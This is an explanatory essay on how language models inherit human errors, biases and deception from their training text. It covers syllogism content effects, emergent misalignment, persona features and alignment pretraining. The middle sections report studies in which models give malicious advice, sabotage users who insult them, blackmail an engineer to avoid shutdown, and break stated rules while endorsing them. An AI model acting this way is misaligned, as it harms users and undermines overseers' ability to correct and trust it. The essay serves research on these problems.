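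In the experiment, people did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The five models also did better on realistic rules, although the difference was only marginally significant for two of them.

The similarity went beyond average scores. On the two simpler tasks, models and people tended to find the same individual problems hard, and models were less confident on problems that took people longer. On the card task, however, their mistakes differed. People most often picked the two cards that the rule mentions. The models made this choice less often and were more likely to pick a card like F, which can't break the rule. This difference is uncertain, because another way of scoring the models' answers sometimes made their errors look more human.

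#### The size of the effect

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured content effects in ten newer open-weight models, using 1,280 syllogisms that cover all 64 types. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B, when it answered at once and when it first reasoned step by step:

| Argument | Conclusion | Accuracy, answering at once | Accuracy, reasoning first |
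|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid | False | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | False | 98.0% | 100% |
| Invalid | True | 67.5% | 86.6% |

The content effect is the advantage when the truth of the conclusion matches the validity of the argument, averaged over valid and invalid arguments. For immediate answers, the advantage is 39 points for valid arguments and 31 for invalid ones, so the content effect is 35 points. With reasoning, it falls to about 10. For Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba trained to reason at length, it falls from 21 points to about 1.

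A small content effect can partly reflect high accuracy, because a model that makes few mistakes can't show a large bias. Reasoning removed most of Qwen2.5-32B's errors, but those that remained were still mostly on problems where truth and logic conflicted. With the four groups weighted equally, these problems accounted for 97% of errors without reasoning and 94% with it.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then averaged a model's internal activity over the arguments it classified as valid and subtracted the average for those it classified as invalid. The difference is a direction that represents validity. They found a direction for truth in the same way. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical, which is much higher than either chance or control concepts would suggest. Adding the truth direction to the model's activity could make it classify an invalid argument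 as valid. Models in which the two directions were more alike also had larger content effects.

So these models have information about logical form, but it is mixed with information about the world. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites a study that traced how information flows through models and reached a similar conclusion.

The problem was still the subject of a research competition in 2026. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the organizers divided each system's accuracy by a penalty that grows with its content effect. FregeLogic combines the votes of five language-model classifiers and settles disagreements with a program that checks the logic formally. It reached 94.3% accuracy with a content effect of 2.85 points.

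### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

*Instructed to Bias* (2023) found cognitive biases in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. It left open whether the biases came from the fine-tuning or from pretraining.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to settle this by swapping the instruction data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each base model separately on each model's instruction data, using three random seeds per combination, and tested the resulting twelve models for 32 biases.

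Each test compares a neutral question with one designed to trigger the bias. In the neutral version of the anchoring test, for example, the model chooses what share of a budget to allocate to some purpose. In the other version, it first answers whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is positive, up to 1, if the extra question raises the model's answers, and negative if it lowers them.

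The researchers then asked whether models had more similar scores when they shared a base model or when they shared instruction data. They used several measures, including the silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, separate groups and near 0 when the grouping explains little. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups using their detailed results separated them almost perfectly by base model. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

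Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, but a silhouette score of 0.104 is low, and much of the variation had other causes. Scores also varied with the random seed. The biases were hardly visible before fine-tuning. On three of them, the base models scored between −0.03 and 0.09, while the original fine-tuned versions scored as high as 0.53. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates a hidden tendency and fine-tuning brings it out.

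The experiment shows where differences between models come from, but not where their shared biases come from. If both base models had learned the same bias from human writing, it would not have helped to tell them apart. The two models also differ in both design and training text, so the text may not be responsible for the differences.

People tend to reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. After its original fine-tuning, T5 showed the same bias, scoring 0.50 on valid arguments, but OLMo scored −0.32, a bias in the opposite direction. This difference is hard to explain as simple imitation.

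The findings also don't rule out removing biases through post-training. The instruction data in this experiment taught models to do a wide range of tasks and hold conversations. Post-training aimed at truthfulness seems to have had a large effect on TruthfulQA, and training aimed at a particular bias might also work.

### Centaur

Training a language model on biased human choices is a more direct way to find out whether it can predict them. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained one on the results of 160 psychology experiments. They rewrote each experiment as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and which key they pressed. The collection, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

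To build Centaur, the researchers added adjustable parameters to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained these to minimize log loss on only the participants' choices, so that training would not go toward predicting the instructions. They held out 10% of the participants for testing.

On these new participants, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 nats per choice, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for specialized models from cognitive science. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialized models. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment.

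Centaur's loss is an upper bound on the entropy of the choices, so Llama's loss must have been at least 0.14 nats above that entropy. Pretraining on general text had not made Llama a near-perfect predictor of human decisions, perhaps because few web pages record such decisions one by one.

Centaur also predicted choices in some experiments unlike those in its training data, Psych-101. In a game where players choose among three options with unknown payoffs, its loss was 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Llama and 0.98 for a specialized model. Psych-101 included versions with two options and with more than three, but none with three. On logical reasoning, which the researchers had left out of the training data, Centaur's loss was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92. These problems came from a law school admission test whose questions normally have five answer choices. If these also had five, guessing uniformly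 would have given a loss of 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's.

#### Does a good fit mean human-like processing?

Much of Centaur's success may come from patterns in the order of people's choices. Someone who has pressed the same key five times may be likely to press it again, whatever the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur beat the specialized models even without a description of the task. It also reports that, on other tasks, Centaur did worse than those models when the earlier choices were missing.

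*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested this on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks without the instructions, and on two when given only the sequence of keys. Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. Centaur didn't switch to J, and again predicted the participants' real choices better than the specialized models did. They conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions.

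The last test is less damaging than it seems. The text still recorded the participants' key presses, which were not always J. A good predictor would stop predicting J once the earlier presses showed that the participant was ignoring the instruction. A predictor can legitimately use those presses, since they are part of the context. Centaur's loss was also significantly lower with the original instructions than in any of the altered versions, so it did make some use of the instructions.

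Tests outside the range of the training data reveal more. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (O'Grady, 2025), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people typically remember about seven. When asked for reaction times, it could produce 1 millisecond. Psych-101 includes a memory test for digits, but Centaur evidently did not learn the limit on human memory as a general rule. Its training did not penalize it for behaving differently on sequences longer than any it had seen.

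Other critics argue that a model can predict behavior without explaining it. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even a model that behaved like a person under such tests might not reveal why people behave as they do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a model of behavior without cognition and says the same method would probably fit almost any data with regularities, whether or not the data came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't.

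These objections weaken Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they matter less to whether a system can predict human error, which it might do by any method. The method does affect how widely the predictions apply. A model that had learned why people forget digits could predict their mistakes on lists of any length, while one that has learned only typical results may fail on longer lists.

### Biases that only look human

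A model can share a human bias without having learned it from human mistakes. Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for content effects. Models might copy the faulty inferences in their training text, or they might rely on believability because it helps them predict text that is mostly believable, just as it may help people reason quickly about familiar situations.

The second origin doesn't require any human errors. Suppose a model learns from a book of arguments that are all correctly labeled "valid" or "invalid", and half are valid. Of the valid arguments, 90% have believable conclusions, compared with 30% of the invalid ones. A model that can't follow the logic can still lower its loss by using the believability of the conclusion. It should give "valid" a probability of 75% after a believable conclusion and 12.5% after an unbelievable one. If it always chose the more likely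 label, its content effect would be 100 points, the largest possible.

This bias is native to the model, meaning that it comes from a limit on what the model can work out. A better predictor of the same book would follow the logic and lose the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that models improved when they reasoned step by step, which fits this explanation because reasoning gives a model more computation before it answers. People who took longer over the card task also did better. But reasoning could also remove copied errors if post-training had taught the models to reason more carefully than the people they learned from.

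A difference from human behavior also doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns against applying human standards to models without justification and against dismissing competence that works differently from ours. The models' unusual choices of cards are evidence against exact copying, but they don't show how well the models can reason.

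Comparing the model's error rate with the writers' rate in the same context would distinguish an inherited bias from a native one. Suppose 30% of people on a discussion forum accept an invalid argument, but only 2% of logic textbook writers do. A model that had inherited the bias would produce text accepting the argument about 30% of the time when continuing a forum thread and 2% of the time when continuing a textbook. If it did so 40% of the time in both, the excess would come from the model itself. Rates from psychology experiments can't replace the writers' rates, because the participants are not the people who wrote the training text.

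Researchers could also test the cause directly by training the same network twice, once on ordinary text and once on a copy with the faulty arguments corrected. The bias would disappear in the second model if it was copied and remain if it was native. With a third text, in which believable conclusions were valid no more often than unbelievable ones, they could check whether a native bias came from the shortcut in the example above. Lampinen and colleagues recommend changing the training data in this way. Itzhak and colleagues considered repeated pretraining too expensive for their study, but a small model and artificial arguments might be enough for a first test.

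## Lies and deception in the text

Someone who repeats the myth about cracking knuckles usually believes it, whereas a liar says something they believe is false so that someone else will believe it. A model may be able to predict a shared mistake just by learning what people believe about a topic, but to predict a lie it also has to account for what the speaker wants and what the speaker thinks the listener knows.

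### A witness who denies being there

In a crime novel, a detective asks a man whether he was at the bakery on Friday night, and the man says he was at home. Suppose there is an 80% chance that he was at home, a 10% chance that he was at the bakery but has mixed up the days, and a 10% chance that he was at the bakery and is lying. He would give the same answer in all three cases, so his answer alone doesn't change these probabilities.

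The reader then learns three more facts:

- A neighbor saw no light in his flat. The chance of this is 20% if he was at home and 80% if he was out.
- A parking ticket places his car near the bakery. The chance of this is 2% if he was at home and 50% if he was out.
- On Saturday he asked a friend to say they had spent Friday evening together. The chance of this is 40% if he is lying and 2% otherwise.

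Suppose the detective now tells him that someone saw him at the bakery. If he mixed up the days, there is a 60% chance that he realizes his mistake and admits he was there. If he is lying, the chance that he admits it is 10%, and if he was at home, it is zero. The table shows how the prediction changes with each new fact.

| What the reader has learned so far | At home | Mixed up the days | Lying | Chance that he admits being there |
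|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the denial | 80% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| No light in the flat | 50% | 25% | 25% | 18% |
| The parking ticket | 4% | 48% | 48% | 34% |
| The request to the friend | 0.4% | 5% | 95% | 12% |

The dark flat and the ticket make an admission more likely because they suggest he was out, but the request to the friend makes one less likely because it suggests he is lying. A predictor that tracked only where he had been would miss this drop. By the end, another denial has a probability of 88% and a surprisal of only 0.19 bits. Like other systematic errors, a lie adds little to the entropy floor once the text has revealed it.

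The prediction also depends on what the man thinks the detective knows, even though the facts about Friday night do not change. While the ticket is still in the detective's folder, a liar may well say that his car never left home. Once the detective shows him the ticket, he is more likely to say that his brother borrowed the car.

### Three claims about deception

There are three different claims one could make about models that learn from text like this:

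1. A good predictor must represent deception.
2. A base model will continue a deceptive text deceptively.
3. An AI system built on that model will deceive people for ends of its own.

Low loss requires a model to represent deception if "represent" means only that the model's predictions change with the evidence of lying, as in the table. The loss has to be very low, as with other rare errors. Even then, it doesn't show that anything inside the model stands for lying. Researchers have to examine the model's internal state to find that out.

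A base model will continue a deceptive text deceptively only if it assigns accurate probabilities to that kind of text and the software samples from those probabilities.

Deception for the system's own ends requires much more, none of which follows from low loss. The system would need goals that carry over from one conversation to the next, deception would have to serve those goals, and post-training would have to create the goals or leave them in place.

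### Inferring who is speaking

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model can learn about writers' beliefs and goals from text alone. In this account, a writer's beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate, which leads to words. The model is given only the words, but it can predict the next ones better if it infers the beliefs, desires and intention behind them.

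As an illustration, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of authors. The first kind believed one set of statements, the second believed another, and the third believed both, including any contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for the first kind of author, the network wrote statements from that author's set 89% of the time.

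Andreas pointed out that GPT-3 scored 58% on TruthfulQA when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. It scored about 38% with the default prompt and below 20% with a prompt containing conspiracy theories. The prompts gave no information about the questions, so GPT-3 evidently adjusted its answers to the kind of person who seemed to be giving them.

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models group truthful sources together by their shared features, such as a formal style. They examined the internal state of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, after it had processed a TruthfulQA question but before it had written anything. Simple classifiers could predict from that state alone, better than chance, whether the answer would be truthful.

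Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers, which raised its truthfulness on unrelated TruthfulQA questions from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. On a different set of misconceptions, false answers again clearly lowered truthfulness, from 54% to 31%, but truthful answers raised it only to 59%, a gain within the margin of error. Part of the large gain on TruthfulQA may therefore come from habits that suit that test, such as answering "no".

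In another experiment, a small model was trained on invented arithmetic in which some speakers usually gave the correct result and others usually applied a wrong rule. The model's internal state contained both results, whichever kind of speaker was answering. Predicting a liar may similarly require a model to represent both what the liar believes and what the liar says, because the two have to differ.

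But the speakers who used the wrong rule could have been either lying or mistaken, as could people who give false answers to TruthfulQA questions. So these studies are evidence that models keep track of unreliable speakers, but not that they distinguish lies from mistakes. A better test would use pairs of stories like the one about the bakery, in which the same false sentence is a lie in one version and a mistake in the other. Researchers could then check whether the model's internal state and predictions differ between the two versions.

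### Continuing a deceptive text

At temperature 1, a base model with the right probabilities would have the man at the bakery deny everything in 88% of samples. It might also have the detective expose him a few chapters later, because crime novels often end that way.

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) found that models can keep up a lie over several questions. After researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to lie, it stood by the lie in more than 80% of cases when they asked follow-up questions, although they hadn't told it to. However, GPT-3.5 was already trained to follow instructions and may have interpreted the original prompt as an instruction to keep lying, so this is only indirect evidence about base models.

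The argument is less worrying for texts that contain no sign of deception. A good predictor should continue such a text with a lie only as often as people lie in texts of that kind, which is probably very rarely in a technical manual.

### From a character's aims to the system's

A model can write the lines of a man in a novel who lies to protect himself, even though the model has nothing to protect. On the simulator view, the aim of the lie belongs to the character.

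Post-training complicates this because it makes one character, the assistant, appear in nearly every conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a theory called the persona selection model, in which a base model learns a large range of characters and post-training shifts most of the probability to a helpful assistant without removing the others. If the assistant's character included a goal and a willingness to lie for it, the assistant could lie for that same goal in many conversations. So it matters which traits the assistant takes from human text, and how easily later training can bring out a different character.

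### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then praised the idea of enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on topics unrelated to programming.

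*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational. The apparent motive therefore seems to matter more than the flaw. Someone who gives an insecure program to an unsuspecting customer probably has bad intentions, whereas a good teacher might show the same program to a class.

#### The persona explanation

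Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects had the same effect. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

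Ignorant advisers also give wrong advice, so it isn't obvious why the models became malicious rather than ignorant. The cause may be that GPT-4o wrote the wrong answers on request, since deliberate errors may read differently from honest ones. But reinforcement learning had the same effect on another model, which wrote its own answers and received only a score for each.

To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. They looked for features that had become more active after the training. The most influential one, which they named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

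Their explanation is that the model had learned many characters from its original training text, some of them malicious. Making such a character more active raises the probability of the bad code or advice, which lowers the loss during fine-tuning, but it also makes the character's other habits more likely. Similarly, the reader who concludes from the request to the friend that the man at the bakery is lying then doubts everything else he says.

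The change was easy to reverse. Training on 120 examples of secure code cut the measured misalignment to 0.1%. Wang and colleagues caution that this may not work for other kinds of misalignment. Models they trained to cheat on programming tasks, for example, became more deceptive but not broadly malicious.

#### Do the villains come from human writing?

The features for such characters form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found internal directions for character traits in OLMo-3, an open model, after only 0.22% of pretraining. The same directions could still steer the finished assistant, so post-training had changed how the traits were expressed without erasing them.

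In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which 17% to 35% of the models' answers were misaligned. Strengthening a single feature in one of the models raised the rate to 62%. To find the kind of text behind such features, they searched a million web pages for text that activated them, and found many stories about villains and domination.

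Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Short exposure to stories about villains is therefore not enough to make an assistant behave like one. The question-and-answer format may matter, since it shows the assistant itself behaving badly. The machine-written phrasing may also matter, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects.

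Other researchers doubt that characters are the whole explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that this line of work relies on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of models' internal states. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal state before the narrow fine-tuning to predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. The effect may therefore be more predictable than researchers' initial surprise suggested. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also cites evidence that the measured percentages shift substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold.

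#### Learning to sabotage from stories

*Story Imprinting* (2026) is closer to deception because it involves bad advice given in a friendly tone. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper is insulted and from then on gives subtly harmful advice while staying friendly. None of the stories contained AI characters.

They then tested the model as an ordinary assistant. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations where the user insulted it.

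The assistant copied some characters more than others. In another test, helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had a different one, and the assistant mostly picked up the helpful characters' habit. A story about a kind doctor who lies might therefore influence an assistant more than a story about an obvious crook. *Story Imprinting* suggests that the influence of purely human characters may conflict with the persona selection model.

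This is good evidence that a deceptive habit can pass from human characters to an assistant, but the habit doesn't appear to serve any goal. The assistant gained nothing by sabotaging a rude user, and the experiment didn't test whether it would plan a deception to achieve a goal.

### Text about how AI behaves

Models train on some text about AI, including science fiction in which machines deceive their makers. If an assistant is a character whose behavior the model predicts, such text could affect those predictions. Researchers tested this in 2026 by changing the training documents.

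In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave the models situations, such as a chance to deceive their developers, and asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action. The artificial documents covered similar situations for only one of the two sets of questions.

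| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing at random would give 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% might only mean that the model was choosing less consistently. The fall to 9% is much harder to explain this way. The fall to 6% shows that the effect extended to situations that weren't in the documents. After identical post-training, the model with the good examples made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, when both were prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest.

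OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging test from March 2026. The company trained a larger model, similar in size to its o4-mini, on documents from the same collection and then taught it to reason with reinforcement learning. Good and bad documents had the expected effects on the multiple-choice questions. The differences mostly disappeared in realistic conversations, and the averages were not significantly different in tests where the model acted as an agent. The model trained on the bad documents did better on one test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI used only one kind of document, added after the main pretraining, so other documents or an earlier start might have worked better.

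#### Stories for Claude

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The paper concludes that Claude's safety training had not covered situations where it acts as an agent, so Claude fell back on what its pretraining text had led it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In a related scenario about sabotage, Claude behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name.

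Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Training on examples of the model refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios had less effect, lowering the average rate of misconduct on three tests from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the average rate fell to 3%.

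In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that documents used earlier in training can also change what a model learns from the same examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

#### How easily later training overrides the documents

These gains may be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose ships for trading runs. They trained one model first on 190 million tokens of documents about following a charter of rules, then on 8,192 examples in which the choice that followed the charter was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

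The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed to favor profit over the charter. This time the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but when asked, it still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

A person who praised the rules and then broke them for money might be a hypocrite or a liar, but the model may just have learned what to say about the charter from the documents and how to choose ships from the examples. Either way, asking the model about its motives would have been a poor way to find out what it would do.

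*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar split. Researchers trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score, as compatible with good behavior. They hoped this would stop the habit from spreading into general misconduct. The model adopted the belief and defended it in debates, but it still became misaligned when it learned to cheat in training. Instructions given during that training that described the cheating as acceptable did prevent the misalignment.

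### Should developers remove deceptive text?

Removing lies from the training text could help because a model can't easily copy what it has never seen. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, removing most discussion of AI cut bad choices by 14 to 18 percentage points. But they filtered for text about AI and hostile nonhuman characters, so human liars stayed in the data. *Story Imprinting* suggests that those liars can influence an assistant too.

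Removing the lies would be much harder. A filter would have to detect lies that fooled their original readers. Its designers would also have to decide what to do with crime novels, court records and warnings about fraud, because an honest account of a swindle contains many of the same sentences as the swindle.

A model trained without such text would also be worse at recognizing deception. Given all the evidence about the bakery, a model that had learned only about honest and mistaken witnesses would put almost all its probability on the man having mixed up the days, because it would give no weight to his request to the friend. It would give him a 56% chance of admitting that he was there, when the right figure is 12%. This error would add 0.59 bits to its expected loss on that answer. More importantly, an assistant that reasoned this way would be easy to fool and little help to someone who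 had received a fraudulent email.

Recognizing lies and telling them are different skills, but they depend on much of the same knowledge. Both require keeping track of what each person believes and wants, so a filter probably could not remove one skill without damaging the other.

Two papers also disagree about whether filtering can change a model's conduct, and neither settles the question for deception. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats durably kept that knowledge out of a model, but that filtering did not protect as well against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. It suggests that such tendencies don't depend on precise knowledge, and the same is probably true of simple lies. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says its results on dangerous capabilities will probably extend to misalignment.

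Developers could instead keep the text and change its context. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrites harmful passages to explain the harm while preserving the useful information. A fraudulent letter could stay in the training data with a note on how it misleads the reader. The model would still learn how fraud works, but more often from writers who expose it.

Adding good examples may also make removal less necessary. When Tice and colleagues combined filtering with documents about well-behaved AI, the model did about as well as with the documents alone. OpenAI's results cast doubt on whether the benefit extends beyond multiple-choice tests, but if it does, developers could get most of it without removing deception from the training data.

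## What a predictor writes when it generates text

The rule for picking words from a model's probabilities strongly affects how many human errors appear in the output, whatever text developers keep in the training data.

At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

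P(text) = P(first word) × P(second word | first word) × P(third word | first two words) × ...

For a perfect predictor, every factor on the right equals its value for human writing, so the product does too. Each possible text is then as likely to come from the model as from people, and the model makes every error at the human rate. A perfect predictor of the web pages that Ringlstetter and colleagues studied would misspell about 2.5 words in 1,000. Its errors would cluster as human errors do, with few errors on most pages and many on a minority.

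### Temperature as a vote

At other temperatures, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 70% of the people who answer a question in writing get it right, and the other 30% split evenly among ten wrong answers. At temperature 1, a perfect predictor gives the right answer 70% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the right answer has a weight of 0.7² = 0.49 and the ten wrong answers together have a weight of 10 × 0.03² = 0.009, so the predictor is right about 98% of the time.

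If 70% of writers instead share one wrong answer and 30% are right, lowering the temperature makes the model less accurate. At a temperature of 0.5, its chance of giving the right answer falls from 30% to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, and that chance approaches zero as the temperature does.

| What people write | Right at temperature 1 | Right at 0.5 | Right near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right, 30% scattered over ten wrong answers | 70% | 98% | 100% |
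| 20% right, 80% scattered over forty wrong answers | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| 30% right, 70% sharing one wrong answer | 30% | 16% | 0% |

Sampling at low temperature works like a vote among the writers. The right answer doesn't need a majority, only more votes than any single wrong answer. Writers who make independent errors split their votes among different wrong answers, but when enough writers make the same error, that error gets the most votes.

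Most slips are independent, so they nearly vanish at low temperature. If people mistype 1% of words, the typos take 100 equally likely forms, and the predictor picks whole words, then a temperature of 0.5 cuts the rate of slips from one word in 100 to about one in a million.

The vote counts strings of characters, though, and the same answer can be worded in several ways. If the 70% who are right use five wordings equally often, each wording gets only 14% of the vote. If those wordings begin with different words and the other 30% all give the same wrong answer in the same words, the wrong answer wins.

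### Can a model surpass the people it learned from?

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model trained only to imitate can outperform everyone who produced its training data. They call these people experts, however good or bad they are. In their setting, the experts all face the same inputs, such as chess positions, and a randomly chosen expert responds to each. With unlimited data, the predictor with the lowest loss gives every response y to an input x the average of the k experts' probabilities:

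f(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

If we score each response, the model's expected score at temperature 1 is the average of the experts' expected scores, so it can't exceed the best expert's. If three experts are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, the model is right 70% of the time.

Lower temperatures remove this limit in some cases. Zhang and colleagues proved that if always choosing the most likely response beats the best expert, then so does sampling at any temperature below some threshold. They also proved that low-temperature sampling beats the best expert when a single expert knows the best response but sometimes picks at random, and when several experts are each reliable on different inputs.

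For example, suppose every chess position has ten possible moves. One player always finds the best move in openings and moves at random in endgames, and another does the reverse. If openings and endgames are equally common, each player finds the best move 55% of the time. A model that averages the two players gives the best move a 55% probability in every position and each of the other nine moves 5%. At a temperature of 0.5, it plays the best move 93% of the time, and this approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

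#### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training networks of 50 million parameters on the written moves of Lichess games, without giving them the board or the rules. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. They then rated each network from 300 games against the engine Stockfish.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained only on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its data.

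Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In games by the first network, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. The average chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points per move, but in some positions it rose by more than 5. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one large blunder, so avoiding a few blunders can matter a lot.

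The researchers attribute the third network's failure to a lack of variety in its training games. In common positions, the moves in those games varied less than in the other two sets, which left fewer independent errors to cancel. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same. This is plausible, but they could measure variety only in positions that occur often, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. It may instead be that 1500 is close to the limit for such a small network playing without a board. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish these explanations.

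Zhang and colleagues add that their results show only the removal of errors and are not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

#### Choosing and combining experts

The proof about temperature 1 assumes that every expert responds to every kind of input equally often. Real writers tend to choose subjects they know. Suppose a lawyer is right 95% of the time about law and 45% about cryptography, and a cryptographer the reverse. On questions divided equally between the two subjects, each is right 70% of the time. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a perfect predictor is right 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90% of the time, even at temperature 1. A model therefore repeats the error rate of the people who write about a subject, which can be much lower than the average person's.

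*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection. It describes two other ways for a model to surpass its sources. Skill denoising is the vote at low temperature, and skill generalization combines facts when no single person knew them all. If one writer knows where a woman works and another knows which town the company is in, a model trained on both writers' text could name the town where her employer is based.

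To test the taxonomy, Abreu and colleagues invented many facts about fictional people and places, then simulated writers who each got some of the facts wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writers' texts. When 100 writers each had only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly near temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to the writers' own.

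Nonexperts often share misconceptions, so their errors are rarely independent. If 90% of writers believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model that gives the majority's answer will repeat the myth every time, unless the prompt points to better-informed writers.

### Typing errors in generated text

Generated text seems to have fewer typing errors than human text. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) examined the words GPT-2 generated that were not in its training data. They found 754 typographical errors among them, far fewer than in comparable human text from the web. Of these, 706 were errors in spacing or punctuation, some of them caused by the software that processed the text afterwards. Only 48 were misspellings, such as "efforteless" and "oceansic".

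The researchers suggest that people make more typing errors than GPT-2 because they write one character at a time, while GPT-2 writes in larger pieces. But a perfect predictor at temperature 1 would make typing errors as often as people do, whatever size its pieces were, so this can't be the whole explanation. Either GPT-2 gave typing errors too little probability or the sampling method removed them.

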